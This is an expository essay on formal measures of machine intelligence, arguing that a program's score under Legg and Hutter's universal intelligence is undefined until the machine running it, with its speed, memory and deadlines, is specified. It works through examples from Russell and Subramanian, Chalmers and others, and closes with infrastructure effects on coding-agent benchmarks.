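# Measuring an Agent's Intelligence: Why the Agent's Machine Must Be Specified, and What That Costs

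## What a formal intelligence score is, and where machines enter it

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical rule that scores how well an agent achieves goals. Psychologists score people relative to other people, so an IQ of 100 is the average of some population. That works badly for machines, whose abilities can differ by many orders of magnitude and change with each generation of technology, so theorists have looked for an absolute scale. The best-known one is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still bases its informal account of superintelligence on this measure, though it says the measure is not meant literally.

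The scale has a gap that matters when the agent being tested is software. Software needs a computer to run, and how well it performs can depend on which computer runs it. To find the gap, we have to go through the formula term by term.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it has to deal with. In each cycle, the environment produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces a stated goal, so nobody has to explain the task to the agent, just as a dog can learn a trick from treats without having it explained.

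Their example is a game in which the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads before they settle. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns 0.5 per toss on average, while always guessing 0 earns 0.25. If the coins might be biased, a better agent would keep count of the results and change its guess when another number seemed more likely.

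Which of two agents is better can depend on when one stops adding up their rewards, or on how much one cares about later rewards. Legg and Hutter compare a quick starter, which earns 0.9 in every cycle, with an explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it tries things out and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. The quick starter leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles.

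The usual remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, is to discount the future by multiplying a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, the agent in effect looks about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, and because they wanted a single definition with no adjustable parameter. They admit only environments whose total reward over an endless run cannot exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if the prize for toss *k* shrinks to 2^(−k), since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then the total reward the agent is expected to collect there. With fair coins and shrinking prizes, V is 0.5 for the agent that always guesses 1 and 0.25 for the agent that always guesses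 0. As Legg and Hutter acknowledge, early rewards must still be weighed against late ones. Each environment now determines that weighting through its own schedule of rewards.

### Weighting the environments

Success in one environment shows only one skill, so to capture generality the formula includes every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some computer program could calculate. Coin tossing is computable because a very short program can give the odds, even though no program can predict the next toss. There are infinitely many computable environments, so the formula cannot weight them all equally.

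Legg and Hutter take the weights from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns ought to do well on average, and it will if simple environments get most of the weight.

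Program length provides a numerical measure of simplicity. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a program that describes it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, produce that object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth.

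The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

Suppose only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 6 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one scores 0.0625 + 0.0141 = 0.0766. A second agent that earns 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.0750 + 0.0031 = 0.0781. The second agent scores higher because it does slightly better in the simple environment, which has eight times the weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. Deep Blue excels in one environment of small weight and fails to exploit even trivial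 regularities elsewhere. Complexity here differs from difficulty, since an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter paper, gives a second way to write the sum. If all the environments are blended into one in proportion to their weights, the agent's score equals its expected reward in the blend. The weighting is the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution over computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s as a starting point for prediction. The weights add up to less than 1, but this doesn't affect comparisons. The score is therefore roughly the agent's expected reward in an environment picked at random from the Solomonoff prior.

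This definition makes the agent with the highest possible score fairly easy to describe, and Hutter had already described it, under the name AIXI, before the measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts from the Solomonoff prior, updates the probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No agent can beat it on the weighted average, although a specialist may well beat it in a particular environment. No algorithm computes K for every object, so neither AIXI's choices nor the exact scores of agents can be computed. Algorithms can approach AIXI from below as they get more computing power, according to Genewein and colleagues, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Legg and Hutter accept uncomputability as a drawback because they were after a definition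 and not yet a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check in full either.

### Policies, programs and the machines that run them

An agent can top the scale even if no computer can run it, because the agent, π, is defined only as a function. It takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter let π be anything, including an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons, and in their 2006 paper they count it as a merit that the measure ignores how the agent works inside.

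In everyday use, "the agent" can mean a policy, an agent program or the agent's machine. A policy is the rule for what an agent does after each possible history, regardless of how that rule is computed. An agent program is the code that produces a policy when a particular machine runs it. The agent's machine is the device that runs the program, with its instruction set, speed, memory and channels for input and output. For example, "Always guess 1" is a policy for the coin game. One program for it prints 1 immediately. Another lists the four ways two coins can fall, does this a million times, and then prints the most common number of heads. With unlimited time, both programs produce the same policy, but on a slow computer with a short deadline, the second might not print a guess in time.

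Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* made this separation in its notation in 1995, more than a decade before *Universal Intelligence*. They write *f* for the policy (their term is "agent function"), *l* for the program and *M* for the machine, which they call the architecture and define as an interpreter that executes a finite number of instructions in each time step. Agent(*l*, *M*) is the policy that results when *M* runs *l*. The value of a policy in an environment *E* is V(*f*, *E*), while the value of a program also depends on the machine and is written V(*l*, *M*, *E*). Legg and Hutter's π corresponds to *f*, and their formula has no term for *M*.

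Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computation out of their definition of intelligence. Several earlier definitions include a clause about limited resources, and they call such clauses "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not repeat them. If someone found a way around the limits, it would be odd to deny that the enormously powerful machines this made possible were intelligent. On their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would be as intelligent as the human, but not more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They regard efficiency, meaning the intelligence an algorithm delivers per unit of computation, as a central aim of AI but a separate quantity from intelligence.

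A policy already reflects any limits of the hardware that produced it, so a formula that scores policies needs no separate term for those limits. But the formula doesn't determine which policy a given program produces. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the lack of any constraint on the agent's computation the "efficiency problem" of the Legg-Hutter measure. The post's remedy is to load a program into a specific computing machine and score the policy that the machine carries out.

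### Two machines and three quantities of time

A measure repaired in this way contains two machines, which are easy to confuse because both may be universal computers. The agent's machine runs the agent, while the reference machine determines how long the environments' programs are and therefore how heavily each environment counts. Legg and Hutter's formula has a reference machine in this sense, inside K, and changing it can change which of two agents scores higher. Orseau and Ring (2012), however, use "reference machine" in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* for the computer that runs the agent.

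Running time can also be taken into account for either the environment or the agent. To make the measure computable, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a quantity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. This penalises slow environments but does not limit how long the agent can compute between actions.

Three separate quantities describe limits on the agent. The step budget is how much computation the agent may do before each action. Orseau and Ring's version of the measure sets it as a number of computation steps per interaction and also caps memory. The test length is how long the agent interacts with an environment before it is scored. The quick starter and the explorer ranked in opposite orders at test lengths of 100 and 1,000 cycles. The trust period is how long an assumed description of the agent's machine is expected to hold. It comes from a later LessWrong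 post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), whose measure starts from such a description.

Step budget and test length depend on each other when a test has a fixed time limit. Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, observes that in real evaluations the agent can adjust its own timing. In ten minutes, an agent that acts every second takes 600 actions, while one that deliberates for a minute before each action takes ten. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this dependence by allowing endless cycles and unlimited computation before every action. Gavane (2014) instead proposed a measure that accounts for the agent's computational complexity.

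Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that favoured no particular hardware, whether silicon or neurons, and every detail of a machine that a theorist writes into the measure makes it less general. A theorist could fix the agent's machine, the reference machine, the step budget, the test length and the trust period. The question is which of these they must fix before a score means anything, and what they lose by doing so.

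## Why a program has no score until its machine is fixed

Anyone who wants to score a program with Legg and Hutter's formula must first work out which policy the program produces, and the program alone does not determine that. The argument has four steps:

1. A formal measure scores behaviour. V(π, μ) depends on what the agent does after each possible history and on nothing else about the agent.
2. A program on its own has no behaviour. It is a string of symbols, and actions come out only when a machine runs it.
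3. Two machines can turn the same string into two different policies.
4. The score of a program is therefore a function of the program and the machine together. Until someone names the machine, the program has many possible scores and no actual one.

Step 3 holds on real hardware. The programming blog Tenderlove Making (2022) shows a short sequence of bytes that runs on both x86 processors, common in desktop computers, and ARM64 processors, common in phones. An x86 chip reads the first bytes it runs as a jump to another place in the sequence, while an ARM64 chip reads them as an instruction to load the number 1,975 into a register and carry on. The programmer had to arrange the remaining bytes deliberately so that both chips return 43, because ordinary machine code for one chip is usually gibberish on the other.

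The choice of universal computer matters because the program needed to compute a given function differs from machine to machine. Universal computers are equivalent only in the sense that each can compute any computable function if it has the right program. Suppose machine U′ can imitate machine U with the help of an interpreter *q*. Then U′ running *q* and *p* together gives the same output as U running *p*, but we can't infer from this what U′ outputs when it runs *p* alone. The interpreter also takes time to run, and for an agent with deadlines, acting late counts as acting differently.

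Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, restates the argument with three functions: *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for whatever interprets it, and *f*₃ for the reality in which the agent pursues its goals. Performance is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so a claim about how well *f*₁ performs by itself is subjective, because the performance changes with *f*₂. Bennett's example of *f*₂ is the universal machine that AIXI uses to weigh hypotheses. That machine is a reference machine and does not run the agent, but the notation applies at least as well to the machine that does. Bennett proposes giving up the distinction between software and hardware and describing the mind as part of its environment. Russell and Subramanian had already found a milder remedy, which keeps the distinction and gives the machine its own symbol.

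### Russell and Subramanian's definitions

In Russell and Subramanian's formalism, each architecture *M* comes with a finite set of programs that it can run, written L(*M*). It takes a program through one time step as follows:

(next internal state, action) = *M*(program, current internal state, current observation)

If the program has not reached a decision when the step ends, the action is null or repeats the previous one, depending on the program's design. Applying *M* repeatedly from the initial state gives an action for every possible history of observations, and this mapping is the policy Agent(*l*, *M*). No action can depend on a future observation, because the internal state carries forward only what has already happened. An action can be out of date, though, since it may respond to something the agent observed many steps earlier.

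Only some policies can arise in this way. The feasible policies of a machine are

Feasible(*M*) = the set of all *f* such that *f* = Agent(*l*, *M*) for some program *l* in L(*M*).

A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the right action, but it is feasible on *M* only if some program returns the right action at the right moment. Russell and Subramanian point out that the feasible policies are a much smaller set than the computable ones.

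They use a utility function, in place of Legg and Hutter's rewards, to score the whole history of the environment's states. The value of a program *l* on a machine *M* in an environment *E* is the value of the policy it produces: V(*l*, *M*, *E*) = V(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*). A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face averages this value over the candidates, weighted by their probability. A theorist could use Legg and Hutter's weights here. The program's universal intelligence would then be Υ(Agent(*l*, *M*)), which is Legg and Hutter's formula with the machine specified.

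Chess shows how *M* limits which policies are possible. Suppose the environment is a series of tournament games against human grandmasters and *M* is a standard personal computer. The perfect policy, *f*-opt, always chooses the move with the highest expected number of points. This definition maximises over moves, so it does not depend on *M*. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would eventually find the best move in each position. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. In chess, that may be 10^50 times too late. The program would run out of time long before then, so the policy it actually produces on *M* is to make no move and forfeit. Russell and Subramanian argue that no program for the PC plays the perfect policy, so *f*-opt lies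 outside Feasible(*M*).

This does not establish how many points a feasible policy must lose relative to *f*-opt. Chess engines now beat the best grandmasters using approximate search, so a feasible policy can collect nearly as many points as *f*-opt would. Depending on the machine and the environment, the score of *f*-opt may be close to the best reachable score or far above it.

Russell and Subramanian's own standard defines the best program rather than the best moves. A program is bounded-optimal for *M* if no other program in L(*M*) has a higher V(*l*, *M*, *E*). At least one such program always exists, because L(*M*) is finite. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 (about 67 million) bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result under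 tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it. Changing the processor or adding memory changes the set of candidates and possibly the winner, so a program can be bounded-optimal only for a specified machine. They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which they hope is more robust.

### What the description of the machine must contain

The single letter *M* hides several decisions. A machine model that is complete enough to turn a program into a policy has to specify:

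- the instruction set, meaning what each pattern of bits makes the machine do;
- the work per step, meaning how many instructions the machine executes before an action is due;
- the memory, including how much there is and what survives from one step to the next;
- the input and output channels, meaning where observations appear and which part of the machine's state counts as the action;
- what happens when no action is ready in time.

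Leaving out any one of these can leave the score undefined, even for a four-bit program such as 0110. In the coin game with fair coins and shrinking prizes, always guessing 1 is worth 0.5 and always guessing 0 is worth 0.25. Suppose two machines each restart the program at every toss, set a counter to 0, and read the string two bits at a time. On the first machine, 01 means "add 1 to the counter" and 10 means "output the counter as the guess", so the program guesses 1 every time and scores 0.5. On the second machine the meanings are swapped, so the program outputs 0 before it adds 1, and it scores 0.25. Without a specified instruction set, 0110 has no defined score. One could average over all possible instruction sets, but only after deciding how much weight to give each.

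The score depends just as much on the rule for late actions. If the machine keeps the instruction set that gave 0.5 but executes only one instruction per toss, the counter reaches 1 and the coins settle before the program outputs a guess. If silence counts as no guess, the program scores 0. If the output channel shows 0 until the program changes it, the tester sees a guess of 0 and the score is 0.25. If the game waits for the program, the score is 0.5 again. In Legg and Hutter's framework the game waits, though Legg and Hutter don't comment on this choice. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, time passes whether or not the program has acted.

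Writing the program in a high-level language such as Python does not avoid the problem. The language's specification defines what the instructions mean on any chip, but not how many of them the computer will execute before the next toss.

### Whether a rock could run the program

A machine model describes an abstract device. To score a physical object, one must also say when it counts as that device running a particular program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is very easy to meet, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a finite number of internal states and a rule for moving between them).

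Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof before arguing against it. His example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it, so no two of the seven minutes share a physical state. We can therefore label every state the rock occupies in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and every state it occupies in the other minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

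This freedom would make an intelligence score useless. If the rock plays seven rounds of the coin game, one per minute, we can wait until all the coins have settled and then label its state in each minute with the winning guess. The rock then wins every prize, for a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128, or about 0.99, although no agent can expect more than about half of that from fair coins.

Chalmers replies that implementing an automaton takes more than matching one run of it. The automaton's rule specifies what follows state A however the system reached A, and the rock satisfies no such rule. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have entered a different physical state, which might have no label. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never visits, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam's labels reproduce only a trace, the sequence of states in one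 run, whereas the automaton consists of all its possible transitions. Similarly, a policy specifies an action after every history, including histories that never occur, so a record of one successful run doesn't identify the policy.

Chalmers admits that there is a way around this reply. A rock containing a clock, which ticks reliably through its states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, would satisfy the stricter condition for every automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concedes that we can't label the inputs and outputs however we like. He claims only that any system with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has that relation. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that always output zero. One does nothing else, while the other first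 works out whether its input is a prime number. If a physical version of the first is given a dial and a memory for past inputs, it also meets the formal conditions for implementing the second.

Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring the internal state to consist of separate parts, in separate regions of the object, that interact as the program specifies. Some false implementations still meet that condition, but they are physically infeasible. One with only three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps.

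Which internal process an object is running matters a great deal for a theory of mind, but less for a score of behaviour. The idle automaton and the prime tester have the same policy, so they get the same score whichever of them the object is running. Whoever runs the test does need to fix the input and output channels before it begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* attributes the general version of this requirement to Jack Copeland, who objected in 1996 that Putnam's labels are illegitimate because Putnam picks them after the computation is given. If we label the rock's states before the coins fall, its list of guesses is fixed, and its expected winnings drop to 0.5 or below.

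Philosophers still disagree about which further restrictions are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 proposal by Anderson and Piccinini that the physical state must give an observer exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state does. A rock warming in the morning sun fails this test because its temperature also reveals how far the computation has progressed. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several automata at once, as a computer does when it runs two programs. If so, choosing a physical object is not enough to determine what is scored, and the tester must also specify which program and which channels count.

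### The case for leaving the machine out

Legg and Hutter could accept all of this and still object to including a term for the machine in a definition of intelligence. They argue that a clause about resource limits is either superfluous or wrong. They make this argument against definitions such as Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the optimal use of limited resources, including time. They also make it against a formal test by W. D. Smith, which uses only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

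Legg and Hutter also don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table, so long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments. This is their answer to the many readers who reject behaviour as the test of intelligence because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table.

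Two more arguments support leaving the machine out of their measure. First, a slow agent already loses reward in any environment that penalizes delay, so a separate penalty for slowness would count the same fault twice. Second, their measure applies to people, although nobody can write down a human being's instruction set or work per step. A measure that required a machine model could not score people, the only kind of agent that everybody agrees is intelligent.

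Pei Wang, whose definition is among those they criticise, gives an answer in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Every real system has finite hardware with a certain speed, and it can't control when new goals arrive or how soon answers are due. Conventional programs avoid this difficulty. If an algorithm needs 3 seconds, the user gets nothing after 2 and nothing extra after 7. In Wang's view, an intelligent system has to cope when the time available is not what its designer assumed.

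Wang objects to Legg and Hutter's idealisation of intelligence. All theories leave things out, but AIXI leaves out the shortage of resources, which Wang considers a defining feature of intelligence. AIXI then serves as the ideal for judging systems that do face this shortage. Wang holds that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. In Wang's view, different assumptions about resources lead to different models of rationality, each correct for the systems that fit its assumptions.

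Wang needs to claim only that some algorithms don't approach AIXI as their computing power increases, though Genewein and colleagues note that others do. Wang's claim is plausible, because a program built around shortcuts may go on taking them on a faster computer. This is a reason to doubt AIXI as a guide to design, but it doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's scale ranks policies wrongly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which would bring it closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts. Wang's definition also doesn't supply a machine model. Resources are insufficient only relative to some goal and some hardware, so applying the definition to a program requires the same list of specifications.

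Much of the disagreement is about whether efficiency is part of intelligence, but the argument for fixing the machine doesn't depend on the answer. V(*l*, *M*, *E*) doesn't reward a small or slow machine. If a rat's brain and a human brain produced the same policy, they would get the same value, as Legg and Hutter want. If someone built the vastly more powerful computer they imagine, it would be a new *M* with a larger set of feasible policies, and the best available score could rise. The machine is specified to identify the policy, which is then scored exactly as they proposed.

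They are also right that one can score a policy without naming a machine, as when the policy is written out in full or when a tester can watch what a person or a finished robot does. But a physical agent's policy already depends on its machine. If a robot is given a slower processor and keeps the same software, it may start missing deadlines it used to meet. The robot has one score before the change and another after it, both well defined on Legg and Hutter's terms. Neither score belongs to the software alone, since the software didn't change. A designer who wants to compare two programs before building the robot has no behavior to watch yet, so they have to specify which processor the robot will have.

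## How speed, memory and time limits change the scores

The choice of processor can change which of two programs is better, even if the processors support the same instructions and differ only in speed. Russell and Subramanian give an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

An agent has to act by a deadline and has three rules for choosing an action. A rule's quality is the average reward for following its recommendation in time. On a machine *M*, rule r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent follows the best rule it has finished running, or earns nothing if it has finished none.

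On *M*, a program that runs only r2 earns a reward if the deadline falls after 5 seconds, which happens half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program that runs only r3 earns one only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which happens three times in ten, so its value is lower, at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

On a machine twice as fast, r2 takes 2.5 seconds and finishes in time with probability 0.75, so its value is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Rule r3 takes 3.5 seconds and finishes in time with probability 0.65, so its value is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Now r3 is better, although the programs, the environment and the deadline have not changed. On a machine half as fast as *M*, only r1 can finish before the deadline.

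| Machine | r1 alone | r2 alone | r3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of *M* | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| *M* | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Twice the speed of *M* | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.455 |

The best single rule depends on the machine's speed. On a machine *s* times as fast as *M*, r2 is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.5/*s*) and r3 is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.7/*s*), and these are equal when *s* = 1.2. By a similar calculation, r1 and r2 are equal when *s* = 0.7. So r1 is best on machines slower than 0.7 times *M*, r2 is best between 0.7 and 1.2, and r3 is best above that. As the machine gets faster, the three values approach 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the scores the rules would get in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the environment waits for the agent.

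A program can also run several rules in turn, so that it has a result to fall back on. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of running r1, r2 and r3 in that order on *M*. The rules would finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so r3 never finishes in time. The value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals the value of r2 alone, and no other sequence does better on *M*. On the machine twice as fast, the rules finish after 1, 3.5 and 7 seconds, and the value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.435. That is less than the value of r3 alone, so the sequence that ties for best on *M* is not the best on the faster machine.

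A known deadline makes the problem simpler. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is then the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With a 6-second deadline, r2 scores 0.5 on both *M* and the faster machine, while r3 scores 0 on *M* and 0.7 on the faster machine. Making *M* 10% faster would not change either rule's score, but making it 17% faster would let r3 finish just in time. With an 8-second deadline, r3 wins on both machines. A small change in hardware can therefore reverse the ranking in one test even though a large change would not reverse it in another.

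In this example, doubling the machine's speed has the same effect as doubling all the deadlines. A tester who reports the time limit but not the machine's speed has left out one of the two quantities that determine the score.

### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to deal with each one before the next arrives. It scores 1 for each letter it puts in the correct bin and 0 for each it puts in the wrong one. It can also reject a letter it has not managed to read.

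The sorter could choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), or about 59% after 1 second and 93% after 3. They compared four kinds of program:

- the best possible sequence of networks;
- the best single network;
- the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, which they call the 50% rule;
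- the network that finishes before the next letter in 90% of cases.

The best sequence and the best single network both did the most useful work per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence was ahead by about 7% on the same hardware. It runs a quick network before a slower one, so it has to reject fewer letters. When Russell and Subramanian made the gaps between letters more variable but kept the average at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

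Which of the two simpler programs did better depended on how quickly letters arrived. When letters came every 2 seconds or faster, the 50% rule did as well as the best single network and the 90% rule did poorly. When the average gap was more than 5 seconds, the 90% rule matched the best single network and the 50% rule was far behind. The assumed accuracy curve is almost flat beyond 6 seconds, so a cautious choice of network loses little accuracy there. A sorter with a different curve would have a different crossover point, or perhaps none.

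### Why a step means nothing without a machine

Running time in seconds depends on hardware, so theorists often count steps instead, as Orseau and Ring do. But a single step on one machine can do the work of many steps on another. The linear speed-up theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows how large this difference can be.

The theorem is about Turing machines, which are idealised computers that work on tapes divided into cells. In each step, a Turing machine reads the symbol under its head, then follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol there, move the head at most one cell, and update its internal state. Suppose a Turing machine solves a problem in f(*n*) steps on an input of *n* symbols. Then for any fraction ε, however small, another Turing machine solves the same problem in at most ε × f(*n*) + *n* + 2 steps.

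The second machine is faster because it uses a larger alphabet. Each of its symbols stands for a block of, say, 60 symbols of the old machine. In 60 steps, the old machine's head can only reach the block it starts in and the two neighbouring blocks. The new machine reads these three blocks, looks up the result of all 60 steps in its table, and writes it down, which takes at most six steps. It therefore runs about ten times faster, after taking *n* + 2 steps to recode the input. However, its table must be far larger, because if the old machine used two symbols, the new one needs 2^60, or about a billion billion.

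The new machine uses the same algorithm as the old one, but in a test that allows 600 steps per action, it can do what takes the old one about 6,000. Suppose r2 needs 500 steps on the old machine and r3 needs 700. Only r2 fits within the budget on the old machine, so it wins there, but both fit on the new machine and r3 wins. A step budget is therefore meaningful only if the theorist also specifies the machine by fixing its alphabet and table.

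Real processors differ in the same way, though less extremely. Some can add eight pairs of numbers with one instruction, while simpler ones need eight. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, recommend units of time that depend as little as possible on hardware, such as the number of processor instructions executed. This count removes the effect of clock speed but still depends on the instruction set. Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, allows for such differences by permitting a constant speed-up of the machine.

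### Fixed budgets and penalties

Schaul and colleagues distinguish two ways to include resources in a measure of intelligence. The tester can limit the agent's resources and score what it achieves within that limit, or let the agent use as much as it likes and then adjust its score for what it used. They cite a 2010 proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a simple version of the second approach.

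They consider the second approach seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it by acting extremely fast and at random. Suppose the measure divides reward by time. An agent that thinks for 100 seconds and earns 0.9 scores 0.009 per second, while one that acts at random after a hundredth of a second and earns 0.1 scores 10 per second.

This is a good objection to dividing the score by the resources used, but it doesn't apply to subtracting a penalty for them. Russell and Subramanian analyse environments where each second has a fixed cost, as when you keep a taxi waiting. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the careful agent would score 0.8 and the random one slightly less than 0.1.

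Subtraction has a different problem, because someone has to decide how much reward to subtract per second. Each of the three rules has 0.1 of quality for every second it takes on *M*, so r3 is the best of them on *M* if the penalty is below 0.1 per second and the worst if it is above 0.1. At 0.15 per second, r1, r2 and r3 score −0.1, −0.25 and −0.35 on *M*. On the machine twice as fast, they score 0.05, 0.125 and 0.175. The order reverses, so a ranking that uses a time penalty depends on the machine as much as one that uses a deadline.

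Schaul and colleagues choose a fixed budget, which the agent divides into a learning phase, where rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back, and if it never switches it scores zero. Its score is the average reward per completed episode in the evaluation phase. Averaging stops hyperactive agents from raising their scores just by playing more episodes. Schaul and colleagues also prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, because the penalty for slowness then depends on how much delay matters in that environment.

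This arrangement lets very different designs compete. An agent that reasons but doesn't learn can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its policy by trial and error can spend most of its budget there. To avoid relying on one arbitrary budget, Schaul and colleagues suggest testing half the environments with the shortest budget, a quarter with twice as much time, an eighth with four times as much, and so on. This produces a weighted mixture of scores at different budgets, with short budgets counting most.

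Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a single test for subjects of any speed, including animals and extraterrestrials. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They define four versions, which differ in whether they account for physical time and whether they can be stopped early. They also require the environments to react immediately, so that any delay comes from the subject.

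Their test requires no information about the subject's hardware, so it can cover people and animals as well as computers. For the same reason, the versions that use physical time score a program and its computer as a unit.

Test length also affects scores. If the prizes in an environment halve each time, as in the coin game, the first ten tosses decide 99.9% of the total, so an agent that learns slowly has little left to win. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe another environment that shows no pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats itself. A shorter test can't distinguish an agent that would notice the repetition from one that wouldn't. To make short tests informative, they use only environments in which the agent can always affect its rewards within a small number of actions. Their anytime test also adapts to the agent's level, so it doesn't waste time on environments far too easy or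 too hard.

### Coding agents with more memory

Today's AI agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. Developers usually test these agents with a fixed budget. They normally set one time limit for the whole task and no deadline for individual actions, so the agent can decide how long to think before each one.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how hardware limits changed a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the memory and processing power of the container, the isolated share of a computer in which the agent works. Of the six settings, the strictest stopped the container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's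 recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

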